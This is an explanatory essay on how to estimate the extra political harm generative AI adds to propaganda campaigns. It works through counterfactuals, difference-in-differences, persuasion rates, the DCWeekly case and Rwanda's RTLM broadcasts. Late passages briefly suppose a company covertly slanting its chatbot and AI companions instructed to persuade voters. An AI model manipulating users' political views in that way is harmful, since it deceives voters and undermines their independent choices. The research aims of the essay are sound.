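# Estimating how much generative AI adds to real-world political harm

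## The question and the background it needs

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Political campaigns and state propagandists use it, and researchers have published many warnings about the consequences for elections and public order. When a propaganda campaign uses generative AI and harm follows, some of that harm would have happened anyway, because the same people could have made and spread the same material by other means. An estimate of how much harm AI adds has to subtract that part, which nobody can observe directly.

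The website DCWeekly.org, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as a Washington news outlet with a large staff of journalists, all apparently invented. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September they began using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Generative propaganda* from scraps of instructions that the model had left in published articles. Two months later the site ran a false story about luxury yachts bought for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media. In December J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, asked on a podcast whether America should go deeper into debt so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. The radio programme On the Media includes the clip in *Russia's Network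 of Ghost Journalists*. In written testimony to the House of Representatives, Snyder (2024) described Vance as using the yachts to justify opposing aid to Ukraine.

The language model may have contributed very little to this. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, traced twelve false stories on the site and found that each began as a video of a supposed witness, usually an actor. The earliest appeared on 31 August, three weeks before the AI rewriting started. The model mostly supplied the ordinary news around the false stories, which made the site look real and may have helped the yacht story spread. But the story also appeared on YouTube, social media and Russian state outlets, and Vance could have seen it on any of them. Steven Lee Myers, a *New York Times* reporter who covers disinformation, told On the Media that the story's influence on the aid debate was "hard to measure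 sometimes".

A campaign's message is its political content and aim, and its tool is the technology used to make or deliver the campaign. The quantity to estimate is the tool's uplift, which is the harm done with the tool minus the harm the same actors would have caused with their next-best method. For DCWeekly, that method was copy and paste.

### What counts as political harm

Political harm means an observable bad outcome in political life, such as political violence, hate crime, votes changed by deception, or people kept from voting. Articles produced, views, shares and changed survey answers are intermediate outcomes. They can lead to harm and are far easier to count, but they can also increase without causing any harm.

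An Iranian operation that OpenAI shut down in October 2026 shows how loosely the quantities are connected. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and write batches of social media comments. They placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, but the comments drew few likes, views or replies. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience, not a count of the people who read the articles. Actual view counts can also mislead. An earlier DCWeekly story, about a shopping trip by Zelensky's wife, got millions of views, but Linvill and Warren found that it spread mainly among people already inclined to believe it. Surveys can mislead too, because a person who agrees with a claim just after reading it may forget it within a week, or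 remember it and vote as before.

By this standard, Vance's remark is also an intermediate outcome. Myers counts a lie that reaches a senator as a success, and it is one for the propagandist. The lie would become political harm if it changed a vote on the aid, but nobody has shown that it did.

For practical reasons, the definition leaves out diffuse damage such as falling trust in elections, which many people fear more than any single deception. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) judged general attitudes of this kind very difficult to measure. They were more hopeful about measuring voter suppression. It is illegal in the United States, so state officials hold records of incidents, and researchers can ask people whether they planned to vote, what information they consulted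 and whether it led them to the right polling place.

### What campaigns use generative AI for

Much of the political use of generative AI is mundane. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, gathered the websites, emails and X posts they could find for 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. Covert operators also use AI to produce both text and images. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

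Audio comes closer to measurable harm. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) lists automated phone calls that mimic a candidate and give voters confusing or discouraging instructions. The usual worry about video is the deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person. One candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for losing. Translation gets less attention, though DCWeekly's operators appear to have used AI to translate Russian state media into English. Models also help to sustain fake personas. The Iranian operators pitched their articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Finally, a model can talk with a voter, either on a campaign's behalf or to answer the voter's question. A chatbot that answers with the wrong polling place could keep someone from voting even when no propagandist is involved.

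A count of deepfakes would therefore miss most of what campaigns do. An interview study in Taiwan and India, also called *Generative Propaganda*, found that Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. Open persuasion may change votes, but not by deception, so it falls outside the definition of harm.

### The counterfactual, and why before-and-after misleads

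A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different, in this case access to generative AI. For DCWeekly, that means imagining the same operators with the same yacht video in autumn 2023, but without a language model.

Older campaigns suggest that the operators would have achieved something without AI. In 1983 the KGB planted a letter in an Indian newspaper to spread the claim that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that the disease came from a US government laboratory, although how much of that belief the KGB caused is itself a counterfactual question. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said that the Iranian operation and a Russian one it closed at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has an interest in a low estimate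 because it sells the tool. Even if the methods were familiar, they could still do more damage once AI made them cheaper.

Simply comparing output before and after a site adopts generative AI can mislead. DCWeekly published more after it adopted the model, but it had slowed down sharply in the two months before, so a comparison with those weeks would overstate the model's effect. Hamas then attacked Israel on 7 October, just over two weeks after the switch, which gave news sites much more to write about. Wack and colleagues used the busier earlier months as their main comparison for output, but they still could not rule out that something else inside the operation had changed when it adopted the model.

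Economists know the problem well. In 1980 more than 120,000 people left the Cuban port of Mariel, and David Card later studied how their arrival affected wages and unemployment in Miami. He compared the change in Miami with the change in similar cities that had not received the migrants. Jaeger explains that comparing Miami before and after would have been wrong because the whole American economy was booming in 1979 and sinking in 1981, for reasons unrelated to the migrants.

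### Randomisation and its substitute

Randomisation deals with other causes by balancing them across groups. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of several thousand people to decide whether they read propaganda written by a model or by a human. The two groups will then be alike in age, party, gullibility and even traits nobody recorded, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If their answers to questions afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the articles caused the difference. The choice of comparison matters as much as the randomisation. If the second group had read nothing, the experiment would have measured the effect of reading propaganda combined with the effect of using a model to write it, and would have shown little about uplift, which is what the model adds.

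Researchers cannot ethically choose towns at random to receive incitement to violence, and propagandists would not cooperate. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, where chance, terrain or an administrative decision gives some people access and others none. Big Think gives the example of John Snow, the Victorian physician who compared cholera deaths in households supplied by two different water companies. Snow had not assigned households to companies, but the conditions were good enough to show that one company's water was far more likely to give its customers cholera.

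Whether such a comparison is valid depends on what decided who got access. If sicklier households had chosen the dirtier company, the comparison would not have shown how much harm the company caused. Political campaigns choose their own tools, and those that use AI heavily differ from those that don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns scored about 20% lower than challengers' on a measure of detectable AI content. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users therefore partly means comparing challengers with incumbents.

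### Two calculations

Card's comparison uses difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change over time in the group that gained access and subtracts the change in the group that did not. In the invented example below, local campaigns in the North gain a text generator between two elections, while a regulator keeps it out of the South. The figures are the number of voters per 100,000 whom false messages sent to the wrong polling place.

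| | First election | Second election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (gains the tool) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| South (does not) | 15 | 23 | +8 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +4 |

A before-and-after comparison in the North would attribute 12 cases to the tool, and a comparison of the two regions at the second election would attribute 9. The method gives 4, because the change in the South suggests that 8 of the North's 12 would have happened anyway. Campaigns in the South kept sending false messages by whatever means they had, so the 4 is already close to an uplift.

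The comparison assumes that without the tool the North would have changed by as much as the South. A bitter local contest in the North alone would violate that assumption. Researchers usually check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier years, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove that it holds for the year in question. Leakage can also bias the estimate. If northern campaigns used the tool to write to southern voters, the South's figure would rise too and the estimate would be too low.

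The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being given access or assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person was exposed to it. It accounts for the fact that some people ignore what they are offered. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 people are chosen at random and invited to chat with a bot that urges them to vote, but only 400 open the invitation. The intention-to-treat effect on turnout is estimated by comparing all 1,000 invited people, including the 600 who never opened the invitation, with the 1,000 who were not invited.

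| | People | Voted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |
| of whom opened the chat | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| of whom ignored it | 600 | 280 | 47% |
| Not invited | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 54 minus 50, or 4 percentage points. If the invitation did nothing to those who ignored it, all 40 extra voters came from the 400 who opened the chat, and the effect on them was 10 points. Comparing those who opened the chat with those who ignored it gives 18 points, which is too high because people who open a chat about voting are keener on voting to begin with.

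Which number to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to allow the bot needs the intention-to-treat effect, 4, because most people will ignore the bot. Natural experiments usually estimate this kind of effect too, because researchers know which towns had access but rarely know who used it. A small intention-to-treat effect can therefore reflect a large effect on a few people.

### The state of measurement in January 2025

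The Carnegie review, published in January 2025, gives a fair idea of how little anyone had measured by then. Lai and colleagues (one of them, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third raised the concern that it would undermine democratic decision-making. Nine claimed to measure impact, but all nine used surveys or one-off laboratory experiments, and none measured political harm. Researchers asked people whether they could tell AI content from human content, asked how far they trusted their own ability to do so, or tested whether exposure affected their memory. Wack and colleagues' study of DCWeekly, published three months later, took its evidence from a real campaign, but its outcomes were still articles, topics and survey answers.

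The reviewers object that laboratory work treats a single piece of content as the main cause of a belief. Outside the laboratory, people bring earlier convictions and meet a claim many times, from many sources. A workshop with sixteen participants then settled on four questions for anyone measuring the change that generative AI causes. How will the study detect AI content reliably? What is the baseline? Is the system under study controlled, or complex and sprawling? What other factors influence the system, and how will the study account for them?

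Detection remains weak nearly two years on. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures that earlier researchers had labelled, half of them AI-made. Judging by its errors, it missed about a third of the AI images. Disclosures of AI use are too rare to help much. The team found one in all the website text and none in a sample of 505 X posts whose images the detector had flagged. Of 129 candidates who had reported spending money on AI tools, the detectors found no AI content from 48%, though many of those tools were for outreach and logistics and would leave little to find. Researchers who know who had access have less need for detection, and the calculation for North and South works without identifying any AI-written messages.

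Baselines are better for some harms than others. Authorities were recording losses from online scams long before generative AI, so a rise would show up in those records. For influence operations, Lai and colleagues found mostly scattered case studies, which are not enough to determine how many operations there used to be or how much they produced.

A hospital is one example of a controlled system, because it can record each use of a model and follow each patient. An electorate is not a controlled system, because voters hear from parties, broadcasters, friends and platforms at once, and the data belong to many owners, few of whom share them.

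Other causes are a problem even when the final outcome is easy to count. The workshop considered whether false AI content might lead people to ignore evacuation orders in a disaster. Researchers can count who stayed behind, but in past disasters people stayed because the order never reached them, they did not understand it, they could not afford to leave, or they had pets or a disabled relative at home. A study that adjusts for such causes one at a time needs a complete list of them, and nobody has a complete list of what affects how people vote. Designs in which chance or terrain decides who has access are attractive mainly because they can work without such a list.

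## Separating the tool from the message: the arithmetic

The amount of political harm in a given place and period can depend on whether a campaign runs and whether generative AI is available. Y(m,t) denotes this amount, where m is 1 if the campaign runs and 0 if it does not, and t is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it is not. This gives four possible worlds, only one of which happens. The invented figures below show how many voters go to the wrong polling place in each world.

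| | No AI (t = 0) | AI available (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign (m = 0) | 10 | 15 |
| Campaign (m = 1) | 50 | 70 |

Ten voters go to the wrong polling place with no campaign and no AI. With AI but no campaign, 15 do, because five people ask a chatbot for the address and get a wrong answer.

People who talk about the harm from AI-made propaganda usually mean Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which here is 70 − 10, or 60 voters. Uplift is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), which is 70 − 50, or 20 voters. The campaign would have misled the other 40 even without AI.

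A campaign's total effect is easier to estimate than the part AI adds, because a researcher only has to compare propaganda with no propaganda. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, measures how much further simulated citizens move towards the campaign's goal than they do in a matched run with no operators. That comparison suits a project meant to trace a campaign from start to finish. Estimating AI's uplift would take one more run, in which the same operators work without language models.

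Experiments that test persuasive chatbots on real people also typically lack a comparison with human persuaders or ordinary campaign material, as *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out. Chen and colleagues added one and found that chatbots built on models from 2024 and early 2025 changed opinions about as much as videos made by people. The chatbots had a clear effect compared with a placebo, but their uplift per person was close to zero.

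### The next-best method

Y(1,0) stands for the same propagandists, with the same aims and budget, still working but without generative AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan took 39 cases in which somebody had used AI to make viewers believe something false, and estimated what similar content would have cost from a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that a video in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI election content was mislabelled and actually featured a hired stage actor.

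A few hundred dollars is a small sum for one video, but a thousand videos would cost hundreds of thousands. Uplift can therefore be large for a thousand fakes even if it is close to zero for one.

If the budget is held fixed, operators who save money on writing by using AI can spend it on advertising or on staff to run more accounts. Part of the uplift then comes from activity that doesn't use AI, and a study that counts only AI-written items will miss it.

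The next-best method also depends on the actor and the date. A government with hundreds of paid writers would lose less without AI than one person with a laptop would. Once older models are free to download, the next-best alternative to the newest model is an older one. The policy term "marginal risk" is based on this comparison.

### When the message and the tool work together

In the table, the campaign alone adds 40 voters to the original 10, and AI alone adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, the world with both would have 55 misdirected voters. It has 70. The extra 15 is the interaction term:

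Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 70 − 50 − 15 + 10 = 15

The uplift of 20 consists of these 15 plus the five voters whom chatbots would have misdirected without a campaign. AI's help to the propagandists is therefore 15. For most propaganda the two figures are the same, because AI does no harm of the relevant kind until someone uses it for a campaign.

Some harms require both the campaign and the AI tool. Suppose a phone call in a candidate's cloned voice keeps 100 people from voting, and no human mimic could have fooled them. Y(1,1) is then 100, and the other three values are 0. Removing either the campaign or the voice-cloning model reduces the harm by 100. Each is responsible for 100% of the harm in the sense that the harm would not have happened without it, so the two shares add up to 200%.

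So nobody can divide such a harm into percentages due to AI and to the propagandist. Uplift still has a definite value, because it measures only how much harm would disappear if the propagandist lost access to AI. An uplift of 100% doesn't make the propagandist any less responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan's prices suggest that cases like this are rare, at least for single images and recordings.

### Campaigns that exist only because of AI

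So far we have assumed that the campaign would exist with or without generative AI. But cheap tools can also lead to new campaigns, and the harm from these is the entry effect. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports the views of trust and safety practitioners, who deal with abuse on online platforms. They worried that easy tools let more kinds of people do harm, citing teenagers who use apps to generate fake nude pictures.

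If a campaign would have run without AI, AI adds Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). If nobody would have started the campaign without AI, the alternative is no campaign, so AI adds all of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). DCWeekly was publishing before it adopted a language model, so Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) would overstate what AI added there.

Suppose ten established groups each mislead 50 voters without AI and 60 with it, and that AI also brings in 30 new groups that mislead 5 voters each. The uplift among the established groups is 100 voters and the entry effect is 150. The total effect of AI is therefore 250 voters, but a study of only the established groups would measure 100.

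The example assumes that newcomers are much less effective than established groups, and there is some reason to expect this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models cyberattacks in which AI leads less skilled attackers to try the hardest kinds of intrusion, and most of them fail. The model therefore gives these extra attempts a lower success rate than attempts by existing experts. An analyst who ignored this difference in the example and assumed that each newcomer misled 60 voters would estimate the entry effect at 1,800.

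Disinformation experts disagree about how much the entry of new actors matters. In *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Ingram that AI lowers the cost of disinformation and "therefore increases the number of actors". But she did not regard volume as the main problem, and Ingram notes a dispute over whether the total supply has grown at all. Settling that dispute would require the baseline that Lai and colleagues found missing.

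### From production to action

An article harms nobody until someone acts on it. The path from one to the other has four links, which multiply:

harm = items produced × people reached per item × share of them persuaded × share of those persuaded who act

Because the links multiply, doubling the output doubles the harm only if the other three links stay the same. A fall in one link can cancel a rise in another.

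AI has most obviously changed the number of items. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models assist state propaganda, notes that current models can write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little cost. It cites Iranian state actors who flooded social media with AI-made images and video exaggerating Iran's military strength during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel. Distribution is a separate matter. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* compares making a deepfake without distributing it to carving a misleading map on the wall of a deserted cave.

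In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all research on AI persuasion has measured only acceptance, because participants in an experiment see the message whether they want to or not. To measure reception, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people the advertisements reached, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

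The two steps can also work against each other. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review of research on online misinformation, which found that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who seek it out. These people readily receive false stories, but many already agree with them, so there are few left to persuade.

People may believe a claim without acting on it. Simon and Altay point to studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how people felt about a candidate or intended to vote. If believing a correction rarely changes someone's vote, believing a lie may rarely change it either. Lies about where or when to vote are different because they can keep people from voting without changing their political views.

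### The persuasion rate

Economists often summarise the acceptance step with the persuasion rate, the share of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of advertising, canvassing, fundraising and the news media. The formula is

f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

In the treatment group (T), a share yT takes the action, such as voting, and a share eT receives the message. In the control group (C), the corresponding shares are yC and eC. The share that would take the action if nobody received a message is y0.

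The difference yT − yC is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the difference in exposure gives the effect per person reached. Dividing again by 1 − y0, to leave out people who needed no persuading, gives the persuasion rate. In the earlier example of a bot that urges people to vote, the invitation raised turnout from 50% to 54%, and 40% of those invited opened the chat. The persuasion rate is 0.04 / 0.4 / 0.5, or 20%. These adjustments can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reaches only 10% of the treatment group, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%.

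The formula follows from two assumptions. Exposure is random, and f is the same for everyone. The share of a group that acts is then

y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0)

which is the people who would have acted anyway plus those who were unconvinced, received the message and changed their behaviour. Subtracting the control group's version of this equation from the treatment group's, and solving for f, gives the formula. Researchers often can't observe y0 and use yC in its place. This works if few people in the control group received the message, or if the message had little effect.

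Exposure is rarely random, because people decide whether to open the door or read the newspaper. In 1998, canvassers in New Haven, Connecticut, tried to visit randomly chosen households before an election and reached 28% of them. Turnout was 47.2% in the treatment group and 44.8% in the control group, so the formula gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, recalculated the rate without assuming that people who answered the door were like those who did not. For the whole population, they could say only that it was at least 4.3%. It would be exactly 4.3% if canvassing could not have persuaded anyone the canvassers failed to reach.

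The formula can even produce an impossible answer. In a separate experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen people in Virginia a free subscription to the *Washington Post*. Jun and Lee counted people as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week, and the subscription raised the exposed share by only about six percentage points. Dividing by so small a number gave a persuasion rate of 110% for voting Democratic. Jun and Lee's own method put the rate between 7% and 63%.

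Researchers often have to guess how many people saw a message, too. *Blameocracy* (2025), which studies the effect of political blame on donations, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% as a lower bound. If the messages reached only a tenth as many people as that figure assumes, the rate is about 9.45%. Propaganda on social media has the same problem, since outsiders rarely know who saw a post.

Jun and Lee's own bounds also require that the message pushes nobody in the opposite direction, but political messages sometimes have that effect. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. These effects would partly cancel out in an average.

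On its own, f compares a message with no message. A 5% persuasion rate for AI-written propaganda is therefore part of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), and estimating uplift also requires the rate for the human-written equivalent. If that rate is 4%, the model persuades one more person for every 100 unconvinced people reached.

### A worked example

Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 articles a year without AI. Each gets 200 reads, every read is by a different person who is not already convinced, and the articles persuade 2% of readers. With AI the campaign publishes 2,400 articles, but total reads rise only from 200,000 to 240,000 because its audience has limited attention. These figures are invented.

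| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 2,400 | +140% |
| Reads per article | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Total reads | 200,000 | 240,000 | +20% |
| People persuaded | 4,000 | 4,800 | +20% |

Output has risen by 140%, but the uplift is 800 people, a sixth of the 4,800 persuaded by AI-written articles. Attributing all 4,800 to AI would overstate its contribution sixfold. Assuming that reads rise in proportion to output would give 480,000 reads, 9,600 people persuaded and an uplift of 5,600, seven times the actual figure.

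The result is very sensitive to the persuasion rate. If AI also made the articles slightly better, and they persuaded 2.5% of readers, the total would be 6,000 and the uplift 2,000. That half-point improvement would add more to the total than all the additional articles. If hurried AI text persuaded only 1.6%, the total would fall to 3,840, and the campaign would have done better without AI. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that f is an average. The last 40,000 readers may be harder to persuade than the first 200,000, in which case the uplift is below 800 even if the articles are as good as before.

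The 800 is the number of people persuaded, which is still an intermediate outcome. If one in ten of them acted on what they had read, for instance by not voting, the uplift in harm would be 80.

The fraction of one sixth is a backward persuasion rate, one of two rates that Jun and Lee (2024) distinguish in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*. The forward rate is the share of people persuaded by the message among those who would not have acted without it. The backward rate is the share who would not have acted without the message among those who received it and acted. The backward rate equals the probability of necessity, a measure that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for deciding whether an event needed a particular cause. If we treat access to AI as the message, and assume that everyone persuaded without AI would also have been persuaded with it,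 the backward rate in the example is 800 / 4,800. A person picked at random from the 4,800 therefore has a one in six chance of being someone for whom AI made the difference.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

The uplift in the example is small because the example assumes that attention is scarce. Simon and Altay argue that this is usually true in elections, at length in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and more briefly in *Generative AI and elections*, written for the Reuters Institute.

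Simon and Altay grant that AI makes misinformation much cheaper to produce, and suppose for the sake of argument that people use AI only for that. But misinformation has no effect until someone sees it, and people have limited time. An AI-written article has to compete with entertainment and every other political message, and voters in an election already get more messages than they can take in. Simon and Altay call this limited attention the main bottleneck.

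They also argue that a larger supply increases consumption of misinformation only if people previously wanted more than they could find. The internet already has plenty of false material that hardly anyone reads, and the people who want it can easily find it. Propagandists can also make more without special technology, by taking a picture out of context or slowing down a video.

An article that reaches readers still has to convince them. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and using a model to improve a video doesn't improve the reputation of whoever posts it. Simon and Altay expect a low-quality phone recording shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a polished video from an ordinary user. They conclude that cheaper and better production will have little effect on elections.

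The argument about demand is persuasive for large, crowded media markets. The argument from limited attention is weaker than it looks, because a limit on everyone's total attention hardly limits a single campaign. The campaign in the example has 200,000 reads a year, and it could double them without its readers noticing any difference in how they spend their time. Its output would grow much faster than its reads only if its new articles took readers mainly from its own older articles rather than from other publishers. A campaign can also use the money it saves on writing to buy attention.

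Greater volume might also affect acceptance. The *Generative Propaganda* interviews in Taiwan and India describe "AIPasta", the use of AI to reword a message many times so that the copies look authentic. A reader who sees the same claim in twenty wordings may think twenty people hold it. *IO Factory* similarly notes that earlier operators of fake accounts could not easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period. However, cheaper production does not remove the legal and reputational risks raised in the interviews.

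Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where few messages circulate, but they doubt that it would do better there than other content. Even if they are right, AI adds the whole effect of a campaign in a minor language if nobody would otherwise have produced propaganda in that language, however ordinary the articles are. The entry effect and the ability to write in dozens of languages are likely to matter most in such cases.

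#### Personalisation

One objection to Simon and Altay is that AI can write a different message for each voter, which would increase the effect per person even if campaigns reached no more people. They answer that tailoring needs detailed, current data about individuals, which many campaigns lack, and that the studies available in 2025 gave little evidence that tailored AI messages outperform good general ones. They add that voters dislike messages that are too obviously tailored, and that campaign staff tend to stay with familiar methods that work well enough.

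A tailored message can reach a voter through an existing platform or through an AI system itself. On an existing platform, AI lowers the cost of writing the message but not the price of the advertisement that carries it. Personalisation there helps only by making voters more likely to accept the message, so its value depends on how much more persuasive the tailored message is, which experiments can measure.

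#### Conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can also answer a voter's objections. But it is hard to get voters to talk to one, as the advertisement that yielded 73 conversations shows. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots, because getting voters to engage with one would then cost less.

People who talk to the same AI companion every day have already overcome that obstacle. Simon and Altay doubt that such companions will change many votes, since there is little evidence that people change their politics to match even a long-term romantic partner. The comparison is not very good because, by their own account, people tend to choose partners who already share their views, which leaves little to change, and most partners are not trying to win votes. A better reason for doubt is their observation that companions are more likely to agree with their users than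 to argue with them, but it applies only if nobody instructs the companion to persuade.

#### When AI does the delivering

The bottleneck argument is weakest when the voter starts the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election is already paying attention, so nobody has to buy an advertisement to reach them. In the 2025 survey that Simon and Altay cite, 7% of respondents used generative AI to get news. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to find information about elections.

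Outside propagandists cannot easily exploit this channel. Simon and Altay note that, as of mid-2025, no AI company had said it would let political parties send targeted messages through its chatbot, and they think it unlikely that a hostile group could take control of one. They cannot rule out a company slanting its own system, but they expect all but the subtlest attempts to be discovered and provoke a backlash.

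Honest mistakes can mislead voters without a propagandist. They belong to Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), the five voters in the first table, and the next-best means is whatever the voter would have consulted instead. Simon and Altay observe that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and that a chatbot does more harm if it replaces a trustworthy news source than a less reliable one. Suppose that a chatbot gives the wrong polling place to 3 in every 100 people who ask. If they would otherwise have used an official website that misleads 1 in 100, AI adds 2 errors per 100. If they would have asked a neighbour who is wrong 5 times in 100, AI prevents 2 errors per 100.

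## Evidence from radio and television signal coverage

Hills block radio signals, so a broadcast can reach one village and miss the next for reasons unrelated to the politics of either. A signal-coverage design compares places that a broadcast reaches with similar places that it misses because of terrain or distance. Economists have used this design to estimate propaganda's effect on harms themselves, including votes and killings, and not just on intermediate outcomes. Most of their estimates combine the effects of the message and the medium, so they may exceed the medium's uplift. A few studies come closer to separating the two effects.

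### How the design works

The best-known example concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority in 1994. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) begins with the station's two transmitters, a 1,000-watt one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali.

Engineers predict reception with software called the Irregular Terrain Model, which calculates signal strength at any point from a digital map of the land and the transmitter's position, height, power and frequency. Yanagizawa-Drott used it on squares of 90 by 90 metres and counted a square as covered if an ordinary receiver would pick up the station there. He defined a village's reception as the covered share of its area, which averaged 18.5%.

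A simple comparison of villages with good and bad reception would mislead. Station owners put transmitters where they expect a sympathetic audience, and Mount Muhe is in what was the political heartland of Hutu extremism. The Tutsi-led rebels who ended the genocide advanced from the north, where reception was better, so there was more killing in the south. High ground also gets a better signal, and people there may live differently from people in valleys.

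The regression therefore controls for distance to the nearest transmitter, for the village's average altitude and for how much its altitude varies. It also compares villages only with others in the same commune, the administrative unit one level up. After these adjustments, the main remaining reason for a difference in reception is whether a hill happens to stand between the village and the transmitter. In symbols, for each village:

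log(h) = β × r + controls + commune effect + error

Here h is the number of people courts later prosecuted for violence in the village, and r is reception, from 0 to 1. The commune effect accounts for whatever villages in the same commune share. Because the equation uses the logarithm of h, β describes a proportional change in h. One of the main estimates of β is 0.484, so full reception multiplies the number of perpetrators by e^0.484, about 1.62, compared with no reception. A village with 20% reception and 400 perpetrators would have had about 485 with 60% reception.

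β measures the station's effect only if the hills that block its signal are connected with violence solely through reception. Errors in measuring reception and violence must not be correlated in a way that looks like an effect. The broadcasts must also not affect villages without reception, or the researcher must model how the effect spreads.

Nobody can prove the first assumption, but Yanagizawa-Drott could test some of its implications. After he applied the controls, reception did not predict a village's population, its density, the direction of its slope, or its distance from towns, roads and the border. The result for roads is reassuring because a hill that blocks a signal might also slow a militia's trucks.

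### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Members of Hutu Power, a coalition of extremists from the Hutu majority, founded RTLM, which went on air in July 1993 and soon became the most popular station in Rwanda. In April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane, the extremists seized the government, and RTLM began broadcasting on their behalf. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defence. They also made clear that the new government would not punish killers and would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. By late July at least 500,000 Tutsis were dead.

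There is no reliable count of deaths for each village, so Yanagizawa-Drott used records from the gacaca courts, which Rwanda set up locally in 2001 to deal with hundreds of thousands of accused people. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for attacks by ordinary civilians. He called the first category militia violence and the second individual violence. He could match the records to census data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

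Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62% to 69%, depending on the controls. Few villages had close to full reception, so the effect of a more typical difference is more informative. A one-standard-deviation increase in reception, equal to 22.5 percentage points of a village's area, raised total participation by 12% to 13%. The effect was slightly larger for militia violence than for individual violence, but chance could explain the gap. Militia violence barely changed with reception when reception was low and rose sharply once most of a village could hear the station, although this pattern has wide margins of error.

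#### Spillovers

The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated the share of people within 10 kilometres of each village who had reception. When that share rose by one standard deviation (18 percentage points), militia participation in the village rose by about 48%. Reception further away made no detectable difference, and individual violence showed no clear spillover at any distance.

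The spillover is large mainly because so many people live nearby. The average village had 4,850 inhabitants, and about 96,600 people, twenty times as many, lived in other villages within 10 kilometres. Their numbers outweighed the smaller effect of reception among them, which per person was only about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village itself.

Interviews with killers suggest how this happened. One told the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld that militia reinforcements drove in from the surrounding area to lead the bigger operations. So a broadcast that persuaded a militia leader in one village could cause killings in the next.

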